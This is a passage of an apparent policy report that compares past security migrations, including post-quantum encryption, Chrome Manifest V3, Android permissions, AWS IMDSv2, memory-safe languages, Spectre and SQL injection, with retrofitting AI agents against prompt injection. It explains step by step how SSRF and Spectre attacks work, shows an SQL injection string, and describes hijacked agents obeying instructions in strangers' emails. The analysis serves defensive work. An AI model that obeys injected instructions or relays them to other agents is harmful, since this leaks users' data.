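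### Post-quantum encryption

The internet is now replacing the encryption methods that protect most online connections, though the official deadlines are still years away. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the current methods. None exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. The US standards agency NIST finished the first replacement methods in August 2024. Websites have mostly adopted a hybrid that combines a new method with an old one, so that breaking only one of them does not expose the connection.

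*Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of the same million website domains from 11 locations in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. Among the 684,494 domains that completed a modern encrypted connection from every location each time, the share using post-quantum encryption by default rose from 31.3 to 47.4 and then to 49.2 percent. About 23 percent of the domains that had not yet switched did so in the first four months, but only 3.5 percent of those remaining did in the next four.

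This slowdown fits the pattern in which the quickest owners go first, in this case large providers that update many sites at once. Cloudflare and Fastly, whose networks deliver other companies' websites, accounted for nearly 70 percent of post-quantum deployment in the panel. More than 75 percent of the domains probably managed by a provider had the new encryption, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those probably managed by their owners. These categories are approximate because Wickramasinghe and colleagues had to infer who controlled each domain's settings.

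Most owners had not upgraded their sites, even though the new method added nothing to the median connection time and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had included it since April 2025. Speed and software availability therefore don't explain why the owner-run sites were so far behind. The safer agent designs reduce performance more than this upgrade did.

National timetables also made little visible difference. Countries that aim to finish by 2030 or 2031 had a lower average adoption rate (32.4 percent) than countries with later targets (45.7 percent), but the gap nearly disappeared when Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared domains managed in the same way. Among owner-managed domains, the rate was 9.6 percent in countries with earlier targets and 8.4 percent in the others. Among Cloudflare's customers, the rates were 93.5 and 94.1 percent. The countries differed mainly in how many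 of their websites used a large provider. The adoption rate for government sites, which many national plans prioritize, was only 38 percent.

The scans show that a distant date with no penalty did little to hurry owners at this stage. They are not evidence that deadlines fail, because the earliest national targets were more than four years away and most were only advisory for private companies. A survey of the ARPANET four days before its switch-off would also have looked discouraging.

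The dates have since moved closer. In the spring of 2026, new research sharply reduced the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break common encryption, and Google brought its target for completing its migration forward to 2029. Cloudflare (2026) set the same target in April, with intermediate steps in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Both targets include authentication, the methods that prove who is at the other end of a connection. Authentication needs post-quantum signatures, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues found none. Cloudflare expects migrating authentication to take years because browsers, servers and certificate authorities all have to change.

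Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Goldberg and Voci, 2026, *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*). It also directs regulators to propose rules that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The order sets no deadline for other companies, but Goldberg and Voci, who write for Cloudflare, expect contractors to sell the same improved products to hospitals, banks and small businesses. The earlier federal order on HTTPS relied on a similar effect.

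The order does not define what it means to "transition" a system. An agency might claim success once its system supports the new encryption, even if the system still accepts the old kind and attackers can force it to fall back to that. This problem arose after 2014, when many servers still supported an outdated form of web encryption for compatibility, although researchers had shown how to exploit it. A deadline for replacing agents' safety architecture would also need to cover switching off the old one.

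### The EU AI Act and systems already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most prominent attempt to set dates for safety controls on AI systems. Its strictest technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers of these systems must build in event logs, resistance to attacks and a way for a person to oversee and stop the system, all of which are parts of a control architecture. An agent that ranks job applicants from their emails would normally count as high-risk, though an ordinary email assistant usually would not.

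These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Owners who had already prepared gained nothing from doing so early, and others may now expect further delays.

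For a retrofit, the treatment of existing systems matters more than the delay. Under Article 111 of the original Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company's existing recruitment agent could therefore keep its old design indefinitely. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the separate duties for such models.

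When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it moved the cut-off for this exemption together with the start of the duties. Under such a rule, every postponement enlarges the group that never has to comply. Suppose that companies would have 1,000 exempt agents with a cut-off in August 2026 and 2,000 with a cut-off sixteen months later, in December 2027, and that they retire 20 percent of them each year. Five years after the cut-off, about 330 exempt agents would still be running in the first case and about 660 in the second.

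The exemption may also discourage companies from retrofitting their agents. Replacing an agent's control architecture could well count as a significant change in its design, and then all the high-risk duties would apply to the improved system. A company that left its agent alone would avoid them. Legislators could remove this incentive by giving existing systems a later deadline instead of an open-ended exemption, as the Act already does for public authorities.

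Frequent changes to agents may limit how many stay exempt. A company that gives its recruitment agent new tools and more freedom to act may lose the exemption within a year or two, depending on what regulators count as a "significant" change. Agents that nobody is developing any more are the most likely to keep the exemption and the least likely to be retrofitted voluntarily.

### Which of these conditions AI agents share

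The ARPANET's deadline worked quickly because TCP/IP already ran on several kinds of computer when the transition began. Congress set the deadline for train control before much of the equipment existed, and the railroads needed twelve years. Agents are currently between these two cases, with working designs but no common standard. A law requiring every agent to adopt one of these designs by 2028 would probably lead to extensions like those the railroads received. A deadline for narrower measures, such as short-lived passwords and a log of every action, would be easier to meet because the technology is mature.

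Enforcement is easiest where one organisation can refuse the old design. A company that hosts an agent can do this for its own product, and model developers already set shutdown dates for old models. MCP has no equivalent of the ARPANET's switches, because agents and tool servers connect without passing through a central network. The nearest substitute would be for the main makers of agent software to agree to reject outdated servers after a certain date. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the eight top-tier members of the foundation that oversees MCP, so they already have a place to negotiate such an agreement. It would not affect self-hosted agents that use no outside services.

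Regulators also need to know whom a deadline covers. The ARPANET had a few hundred hosts and the railroad regulator oversaw 41 railroads, but there are tens of thousands of MCP servers, and many self-hosted agents can't be detected from outside. A law could still apply to a smaller group, such as agents that make payments or handle medical records, and require their owners to register them. Regulators would find it hard even to measure how many of the other agents had migrated.

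Liability is attractive for business agents because it does not require a complete list of owners, but it does require evidence of who was at fault. In a card payment, the records show whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal read it. If an email assistant leaks a client's file, the cause could be the model, the harness, a tool server or a permission an employee granted, and many agents do not keep the logs needed to identify it. Courts and insurers would also need an agreed minimum standard, comparable to the chip terminal, before a company could know it had done enough to avoid liability.

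Whether a deadline holds also depends on how much disruption users will tolerate. The ARPANET's managers could cut off research sites for two days as a rehearsal. Congress could not credibly threaten to stop the trains, so it gave the railroads an extension. Most companies could still manage for two days without an email assistant. A threat to switch agents off will be less believable once they process payroll or hospital admissions, which is a reason to set and test a switch-off date early.

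## Changes imposed by the owner of a software platform

The owner of a software platform can set a deadline without a law, because it controls the terms on which other developers' programs run. Google has used this power to restrict what Chrome extensions and Android apps may do. The Android change took about three years from release to enforcement, and the Chrome change took nearly seven from announcement to switch-off. In 2019, Amazon released a safer way for its rented servers to obtain credentials, but it has never required every customer to use it. In 2025, about half of the servers in a yearly scan enforced it.

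The owners also differed in how hard they pushed a new design. An owner can make the design optional for developers, make it the default for new software, or enforce it by refusing the old one.

### Chrome's Manifest V3

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking advertisements. By October 2018 Chrome's store offered more than 180,000 of them, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users actively used at least one, according to Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018). That month Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for what extensions may do.

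Under the old rules, Manifest V2, a Chrome extension could download new code from its developer's server after Google had approved it. Google believed that attackers used this to get past its malware checks (TechRadar's *Google Chrome is cracking down on extensions*). Better reviewing could not have fixed this, because reviewers never saw the downloaded code. Manifest V3 requires developers to put all their code in the package that Google reviews.

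Extensions also lost the power to block web requests with their own code. Under the old rules, when a page tried to load an advertisement, Chrome paused the request while the ad blocker's code checked whether to let it through. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block everything from this domain", and Chrome applies them itself. Extensions can also no longer run continuously in the background, a change that Payne (2026), in *Manifest V2 is officially dead*, describes mainly as a way to save memory.

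Developers of ad blockers objected because a list of rules can't do everything a program can, and Chrome limited the number of rules. They also doubted Google's reasons. When Vincent (2019) shared two posts defending the change in *Blog posts on the motivations for webRequest changes*, one developer replied that the privacy argument made "absolutely zero sense". The developer had a point, since extensions could still get permission to watch requests and had lost only the ability to block them with their own code. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so it would benefit from weaker ad blockers. The ban on downloaded code did close a security hole, whatever Google's motives were.

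Google responded with concessions and delays. In *The Story So Far*, a 2019 blog post, it said it had added functions to the rule system after hearing from developers. It also let extensions installed by company administrators keep the old blocking method. Later it raised the limits on rules and let developers update some rules without publishing a new version. In November 2023, Chrome for Developers' *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* quoted the chief technology officer of AdGuard, a maker of ad blockers, as confident that products like AdGuard's would keep working. Payne estimates that the new ad blockers are good enough for 95 percent of ordinary browsing, but gives no supporting data. People who rely on very long custom lists or on scripts that alter pages still have fewer options than before.

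The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public extensions built on the old rules in January 2022. Under an earlier timetable from Chrome for Developers, Google could have started experimentally switching off existing ones for ordinary users in June 2023, but it suspended that timetable while it worked on the complaints. According to Chrome for Developers' *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the switch-off for ordinary users began in October 2024, sixteen months later than the earlier timetable allowed. It reached all users in March 2025, though they could turn their old extensions back on until July. Companies could exempt their employees until the next version, Chrome 139. Google removed the last old extensions from the store on 31 August 2026.

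Most active developers moved to Manifest V3 before the switch-off. In May 2024 Google said that 85 percent of actively maintained extensions already ran on it, as reported in Android Authority's *Chrome will begin phasing out old extensions with Manifest V3 next week* (2024). Google's own figure leaves out unmaintained extensions, which were the least likely to move. Chrome stopped running those too at the switch-off.

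### Android's runtime permissions

Until 2015, Android users had to grant every permission an app requested or not install it. If a battery app requested access to contacts, for example, the user could not refuse that permission alone. Users could withdraw a permission later only by uninstalling the app. About a third of apps requested more permissions than they needed, partly because poor documentation left developers unsure which to request (*DPerm* (2017)).

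Starting with Android 6.0, which Google released in October 2015, apps built for the new version had to ask for each sensitive kind of access, such as the camera or location, while they were running. Users could refuse, or change their minds later in the phone's settings.

Google gave developers about three years to move their apps to runtime permissions. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) says it did so because Android ran on so many different devices. Apple in 2012 and Microsoft in 2007 had made comparable changes compulsory for any app that was to run on their latest systems. Each Android app declares which version of the system it targets. If an app targeted an older version, even a new phone granted all its permissions at installation, although the user could revoke them later (*Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps*, 2021). Developers could therefore keep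 the old behaviour by continuing to target an old version, while still publishing new features and bug fixes.

*Droid M+* (Gasparis, Aqil and colleagues, 2018) found that 62.6 percent of 4,743 top free apps had moved to Android 6.0's permission model by June 2017, twenty months after its release. *Intra-Library Collusion* (2017) found a share of about 40 percent in a different sample. About 64 percent of the apps that had not moved had received an update since Android 6.0 came out, so their developers were still working on them.

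Effort was one reason for the delay. Developers had to check for permission before every sensitive action and write code to handle refusals. The developers of K-9 Mail, a popular email app, discussed how to do this for almost two years (*Aper*, 2022). In a survey by Gasparis and colleagues, about 54 percent of the developers who responded had not moved because they found it hard and had no tool to help. The researchers had built such a tool, so they had an interest in this explanation, but the K-9 Mail discussion supports it.

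Some developers also stood to lose access to data. Mayya and Viswanathan followed 13,599 popular apps from April 2016 to March 2018. They counted a permission as essential if more than 75 percent of similar apps requested it, as navigation apps do with location. Apps with many non-essential permissions were slower to adopt the new version of Android, which restricted that access. The work of changing the code for each permission does not seem to explain the delay, because essential permissions need the same work and were not associated with delay. The late apps had also not been slow to adopt the previous version of Android, which did not restrict their access to data. This is good evidence that some developers delayed on purpose, although their motives are inferred from their behaviour.

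In December 2017 Google announced that its Play store would require apps to target a recent version of Android (Android Developers Blog, 2017). The rule applied to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from that November, according to Android Central's *Changes to Google Play Store will require apps to be optimized*. The minimum was Android 8.0. Apps that targeted 8.0 came under the permission rules introduced in 6.0, so developers could no longer release even a small bug fix without adopting those rules. Google raised the minimum for new apps to Android 9 in August 2019, as Neowin reported.

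Google enforced the new permissions on maintained apps three years and one month after releasing them and eleven months after announcing the rule. Apps that were never updated again could stay as they were. The adoption studies collected their data before November 2018, so they measure what developers did when they had a choice, not the effect of the rule.

Moving to the new system did not always give users much control. Of the 2,671 apps that had moved and needed sensitive permissions, Gasparis and colleagues found 80 that shut down if the user refused a non-essential permission. Mayya and Viswanathan estimate that moving led apps to cut their non-essential permissions by only about 6 percent.

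### Amazon's metadata service

Programs running on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) often need to use other Amazon services, such as file storage. They get temporary credentials from a metadata service, which each server has at a fixed internal address. The original version of this service answered any simple request from inside the server, which an attacker could exploit.

1. A company's website offers to fetch a picture from any link a visitor enters.
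2. The attacker enters the internal address of the metadata service.
3. The website sends the request from its own server, so the metadata service replies with the credentials.
4. The website shows the reply to the attacker.
5. The attacker uses the credentials to read the company's files.

Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The website acts as a confused deputy, much like an agent that obeys a stranger's email. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) lists a breach at the bank Capital One among several prominent cases.

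Amazon released a second version of the service in November 2019. A program must first obtain a secret token, using a less common type of request that attackers can rarely make a website send, and then include the token in every later request. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request appears to have come through an intermediary, and by default the token can't travel beyond the server. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reported that this design stops the vast majority of the real-world vulnerabilities the company examined.

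The second version protects a server only if its owner turns off the first, because otherwise an attacker can use the old kind of request. Amazon left both versions on by default, described the old one as "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it.

For more than three years, Amazon mostly offered IMDSv2, the new version of its Instance Metadata Service, as an option. It then began changing defaults. Amazon Linux 2023, an operating system released in March 2023, accepted only IMDSv2 unless the owner chose otherwise. In November, Amazon made the same change to the quickest way of launching a server from its website, and AWS promised to do so for new server types from mid-2024 (*Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default*, 2023). In March 2024, AWS added a setting that lets customers make IMDSv2 the default for all their future servers in a region, but it doesn't change the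 servers they already have (AWS, 2024).

The best record of adoption comes from Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software. In September 2022, nearly three years after the release, only 7 percent of its customers' servers enforced the new version. The share rose to 21 percent in 2023 and 32 percent in 2024 (Datadog Security Labs). *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) puts it at about half in 2025. That is the latest figure, because Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) dropped the measure.

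These numbers come from Datadog's own customers, and Datadog profits when companies worry about their settings. The sample also grew from more than 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands later. Datadog acknowledges the bias but considers its customers diverse enough to represent AWS users. Companies that pay for monitoring may well be more careful about security than others, in which case the share among all AWS users would be lower.

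Much of the increase came from new servers. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 42 percent of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced the new version, compared with 10 percent of those more than a year old. From 2024 to 2025 the unprotected share fell by about a quarter, from 68 to about 50 percent. Far fewer than a quarter of the old servers may have changed their settings, however, because companies constantly delete cloud servers and launch new ones.

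Many owners failed to act even though the change would have been technically easy. In the 2024 scan, 70 percent of servers had used only the new version for two weeks, while 32 percent required it. The owners of at least 38 percent of servers could therefore probably have turned off the old version without breaking anything, except perhaps programs that run less than once a fortnight. Turning it off takes effect immediately and doesn't require a restart, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. These owners had already updated their software, which is the difficult part of the migration, but weren't getting the protection.

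Seven years after the release, AWS customers still decide whether to enforce the new version. Even if they turn on the strictest setting for an account, existing servers that accept the old version continue to do so. *Deprecated in AL2027*, AWS's notes on a preview of its next operating system, says only that a later one is "likely" to require the new version. Meanwhile, Datadog warned in 2026 that autonomous AI agents can now combine exposed metadata with other common weaknesses in attacks that last several days.

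### Offering, defaulting and enforcing

| | Chrome extensions | Android permissions | Amazon metadata service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or released | October 2018 | October 2015 | November 2019 |
| Rule or default for new software | New public extensions, January 2022 | New apps, August 2018 | Some new servers, from March 2023 |
| Enforced on existing software | October 2024 to July 2025 | Updates to apps, November 2018 | Not enforced by Amazon |
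| Main delay | Earlier switch-off timetable abandoned | Three-year window from the start | More than three years before the first change of default |
| Main exceptions | Companies, until Chrome 139 | Apps that publish no updates | Existing servers, and owners who turn the old version on |
| Measured adoption | 85% of maintained extensions (May 2024) | 62.6% of top free apps (June 2017) | About half of servers (2025) |

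The adoption figures cover different things, so they can't show exactly how much each measure achieved. But offering a new design clearly worked better on Android than at Amazon. Android developers who moved to the new design got the system's newest features, and those who didn't risked a lower ranking for their apps in the store. Amazon's customers gained only security from the new design, and the 2022 scan found that very few enforced it. This contrast fits Ozment and Schechter's advice to bundle security with something people already want.

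Changing the default worked well for new servers but had little effect on old ones, so a default can complete a migration only if people eventually replace their old systems. Amazon's file storage has a similar history. In April 2023 Amazon began blocking public access to new storage folders by default, and Datadog found that the share of folders with such a block rose from 73 to 79 percent between 2023 and 2024. By 2025 Tafani-Dereeper described adoption as levelling off.

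Which existing systems enforcement reaches depends on where the platform owner applies it. Google Play checked apps when developers submitted them, so it missed abandoned apps, whereas Chrome checked extensions when users tried to run them, so abandoned extensions stopped working. Chrome's approach was more disruptive, and Google waited to enforce it until most active developers had moved. Google was similarly cautious with its browser warnings for unencrypted sites.

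### Agent platforms and app stores

An AI company that runs both an agent and a store of approved tools could impose a safer design in the same way. It could require the design first for new tools and then for updates, and finally have the agent refuse any tool that had not adopted it. For example, the store could reject tools that lack the exact output descriptions CaMeL needs, so developers would have to write them.

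The owner can impose changes only on what runs on its platform. Agents can connect to many MCP servers directly, without going through a store, so a rule for store submissions wouldn't cover those servers. A check in the agent software would cover them, as Chrome's check caught abandoned extensions. Neither the rule nor the check would bind someone who runs an open-source agent and can remove the check. For business agents, a model provider could refuse requests from outdated software, but it often can't see how a customer's harness handles untrusted text or whether it asks a person before sending an email.

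Platform owners also have commercial reasons to wait. Useful tools attract customers, and a company whose calendar tool stops working may switch to a rival's agent. Large customers are likely to ask for exemptions, though Amazon's did not need to, because the old version of its metadata service stays available to everyone. Amazon runs the service and could stop answering old-style requests, but this would break software that paying customers depend on, which is probably the main reason it has not done so. Similarly, when Amazon replaced its agent platform Bedrock Agents Classic, it closed the platform to new customers on 30 July 2026 but let current ones stay (Classmethod (2026)).

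A platform owner sometimes benefits from a change it imposes. Google had a reason to weaken ad blockers, and an AI company that sells its own email tool might write security rules that rival tools struggle to meet. Developers would then have good reason to distrust and resist the rules, which could delay even the parts that make users safer.

Chrome's case is the closest of the three to a full retrofit of agents, because Manifest V3 also removed functions people used. Google had to restore some of them before it could enforce the change. Agent platforms would probably face similar delays if they imposed today's replacement designs on work that depends on reading untrusted text. Amazon's new version removed almost nothing, so its slow adoption suggests that owner-run systems can be slow to switch even when the replacement works well.

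AI coding tools should reduce the kind of effort that held back many Android developers, but they would not change the incentives of developers who wanted to keep collecting data. If agent tools follow the same pattern, those that request the most unnecessary access will move last, and the share of tools that have moved will overstate how much safer users are. A platform would also need to test how tools behave after moving, since a tool could meet the formal requirements but still request every permission at once and not work without them.

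A minimum requirement that rises over time, like Google Play's, may suit agents better than a single deadline, because researchers are still improving the replacement designs. A store could first require short-lived credentials and a log of every action, then require exact descriptions of tool outputs a year later. It could require separate channels for instructions and data once a standard for them exists.

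## Design flaws that could only be partly repaired

The platform owners had working replacements to impose, but some older flaws lie in foundations that are harder to replace. Programmers have known since 1972 that memory-handling errors create security holes, yet they still ship code with these errors. Processors still leak data through a weakness disclosed in 2018. SQL injection had a complete fix early on, but attacks peaked more than a decade after its discovery. Android's developers made the most progress, by leaving most old code alone and writing new code in safer languages. That approach would work less well for AI agents, because flaws in old code become fewer as people find and fix them, while an old agent can stay vulnerable to prompt injection for as long as it runs.

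### Memory-unsafe languages

C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, leave programmers to keep track of memory. If a program sets aside 16 bytes for a name but copies in 40 bytes from a user, the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address at which the program should continue, an attacker can replace it and take over the program. A length check fixes one such bug, but C compilers accept code without the check, so programmers keep adding bugs of the same kind.

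Rebert and Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design*, trace the first report of memory flaws to 1972. At first, developers patched each flaw after someone found it. Later, they added mitigations that make flaws harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a secret value stored next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the canary too, and the program then stops before using the address. Developers also began fuzzing their programs, feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs to make them crash. Google (2024) argues that all these methods carry recurring costs and leave the root cause in place. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, examined 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects and found that fuzzing had not significantly shortened the time memory flaws stayed in the code.

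The real fix is a language that rules out memory errors. Java has done this since the 1990s, but it does not give programmers the control over hardware that much of an operating system needs. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, offers control similar to C++'s. Its compiler and built-in checks prevent memory errors except in sections that the programmer marks as "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

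Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, but did not set out to convert the old code. The table combines figures from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), its 2024 post and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory flaws reported in Android | Share of all its reported flaws | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | The move to safer languages begins |
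| 2022 | 85 | 36% | Most new code is in memory-safe languages |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | Google adds about as much Rust as C++ |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% | Google adds slightly more Rust than C++ |

Memory errors also tend to be the most dangerous flaws. In 2022 they made up 36 percent of the total but 86 percent of those Google rated critical.

The number fell even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google explains this by the way flaws age. Developers gradually find and fix them, so most of the remaining ones are in recent code. If flaws last *λ* years on average, the share of a batch still in the code after *t* years is roughly

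e^(−*t*/*λ*).

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 14 percent remain after five years, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average of about four years, ranging from two in the browser Chromium to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Using their figures, Google estimates that new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line. With either average, an hour spent writing a new feature in Rust should prevent more flaws than an hour spent converting old code.

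The formula also provides a rough check on Android's results. If developers had added no memory flaws after 2019, and discoveries had fallen in proportion to the flaws that remained, the number found would have dropped from 223 in 2019 to about 30 in 2024. The projected total for 2024 was 36, even though Google was still adding C++ code, so safer new code probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Google suggests that hardening the old code helped, but it had noted in 2022 that there was no comparable shift in other projects using the same hardening tools.

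Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that discoveries of flaws may also fall because people search less. Still, other software shows a similar pattern. Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that the operating system OpenBSD became less vulnerable over 22 years and the browser Firefox over nine, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

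Developers also had reasons besides security to adopt Rust. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than comparable changes in C++, and that developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google measured its own teams, and the projects that chose Rust may have differed from the others. But if the results are even roughly right, Rust also saved developers work, which most of the safer agent designs do not.

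### What remains in old code

In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a memory overflow dating from April 2008 in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in the software that starts a computer. If flaws lasted four years on average, only about 1 percent would last 18 years. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker who can reach a server while it starts up over a network may be able to run code before the operating system loads. The package containing the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

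Anthropic's model also wrote a fix, tests for it and versions for older releases. But hardware makers still have to deliver new firmware for each server model, which could take months, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). AI thus sped up finding and fixing the flaw more than delivering the fix. Attackers can search old code with AI too, so leaving that code in place is probably riskier now than when Android's developers chose to.

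AI also makes it easier to convert old code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using it to help rewrite giflib, an old C library for reading images, in Rust. The new version ran as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight, as InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports. The think tank IFP argues that people now take longer to review such translations than AI takes to produce them.

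Developers can also convert the most exposed parts first. Chromium's developers replaced the components that read PNG images, web fonts and a common data format called JSON, because these handle material from strangers. Elsewhere, Google has added automatic length checks to the standard building blocks of its C++ code. This removes many overflows without a rewrite, but C++ "will not become fully memory-safe", according to the Google post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?*

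Memory errors still cause up to 70 percent of serious security flaws across the industry, according to Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*. Rust code has memory errors too. In November 2026, Bae's *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* described some that Microsoft researchers had found with an AI scanner. Some of these could affect programs written entirely in safe Rust, because the library uses unsafe code underneath. Such errors are still much rarer in Rust than in C++. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its older C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, which was caught before release.

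### Spectre and Meltdown

Fetching data from memory takes a processor much longer than calculating with it. To avoid waiting, processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that measures traces the discarded work leaves behind.

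1. A program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading the list at that position.
2. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
3. The attacker requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. While the check is still waiting for data, the processor reads the secret byte early.
4. Still working ahead, the processor uses the byte's value to choose which of 256 memory locations to load next. The contents of that location go into the cache, a small and very fast store.
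5. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the cache keeps the loaded data.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the value of the byte.

The program contains no bug, since it checks the position correctly. The leak comes from a technique that makes processors fast.

Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel chips. Operating systems blocked it by hiding nearly all of that memory from running programs. This adds work every time a program calls the operating system, so programs that call it constantly slowed down the most. Intel began selling processors with a built-in fix later in 2018, but owners of older machines had to keep the slower software protection until they bought new ones.

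Spectre has proved much harder to remove. Programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait for a check to finish, but this gives up the speed gained from prediction at that point in the program, as *PerSpectron* (2026) explains. Intel and AMD also added controls on how processors predict certain jumps in a program, which had a high overhead in tests. A software technique called retpoline instead diverts the prediction into a harmless loop. Many defences either slow the system considerably or stop only one variant of the attack. Turning off prediction would prevent every variant but make processors far slower, so engineers settled for protecting the places they considered most exposed.

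Attackers have continued to find gaps. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, August 2026) reported that two MIT researchers had got past Intel's and AMD's protections. They exploited the few nanoseconds between when a protection clears the processor's state and when the processor uses it. Their attack read a Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD moved to correct the problem, while Intel chose to pay a bounty instead. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, September 2026) described another variant, which targets the part of a browser that turns a web page's code into machine instructions.

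Newer kinds of processor can have the same flaw. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that RISC-V chips from two makers are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. On one of them, researchers extracted the operating system's memory at 338 bytes per second. At that speed, an attacker who knows where to look could copy a 32-byte encryption key in about a tenth of a second. The software defences for older chip families do not transfer directly to RISC-V, so engineers have to rebuild much of the protection.

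### SQL injection

Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by joining a typed name to a database command:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the condition becomes `customer = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's orders.

A parameterised query keeps the command and the data apart. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This removes the flaw from that query completely, so new attacks can't exploit it either.

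Programmers could use parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection by the late 1990s, about the time the attack became known. According to David C, attacks still peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few site owners had protected them. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. The delay was in adopting the fix, which already existed and did not limit what visitors could do on a site.

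SQL injection still occurs because programmers have to use placeholders in every query. A large application may contain thousands of queries, and a single one built the old way can expose the whole database. Placeholders also work only for values. If a website lets visitors choose which column to sort by, its programmer has to put the column's name into the command itself and may forget to check it. In 2023, criminals exploited an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than a thousand organisations.

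### Replacing old systems or only building new ones safely

| Flaw | Recognition | Early mitigation | Real fix | What remains in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 1972 | Patches, then checks in running programs | Memory-safe languages, in most new Android code by 2022 | Large amounts of old C and C++ |
| Meltdown | 2018 | Hiding the operating system's memory | New processors from late 2018 | Old processors that rely on software |
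| Spectre | 2018 | Barriers and limits on prediction | None that keeps the full speed | New variants, and new chips with the flaw |
| SQL injection | 1990s | Filtering what users type | Parameterised queries, late 1990s | Queries built the old way |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Filters and training | None within current models; designs that contain it since 2025 | Agents that mix instructions with outside text |

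Making only new systems safe takes much less work than replacing old ones. This worked for Android because its old code became less dangerous with age. Each memory flaw is a separate mistake, and once developers fix it, nobody can exploit it in that code again.

Prompt injection doesn't become less of a threat as an agent ages, because an attacker whose message fails can rephrase it. An email assistant that a company built in 2025 and never updated will be at least as exposed in 2030, and probably more so, because attackers will have had five more years to improve. It may also have access to more of the company's data by then. The total risk from old agents therefore falls only when owners update them, restrict them or turn them off. Even if new tool servers had a secure default, the old ones would still need a date by which they must be retrofitted or retired.

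Old parts can also undermine new ones. When a program combines Rust and C++, an error in the C++ code can corrupt the memory that the Rust code uses. Similarly, a hijacked old agent can pass an attacker's instruction to a newer one. Following Chromium's example, a company could convert the agents that read messages from strangers and can also send data or money before those that only summarise the company's own documents.

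Of these cases, Spectre is the closest technical match to prompt injection. In both, the weakness comes from what makes the technology useful, so protection reduces performance. The NCSC's argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix also applies to Spectre, at least for processors that rely on prediction. Researchers also keep getting past partial defences against Spectre, much as Gray Swan's retrained attacker got past Opus 5's.

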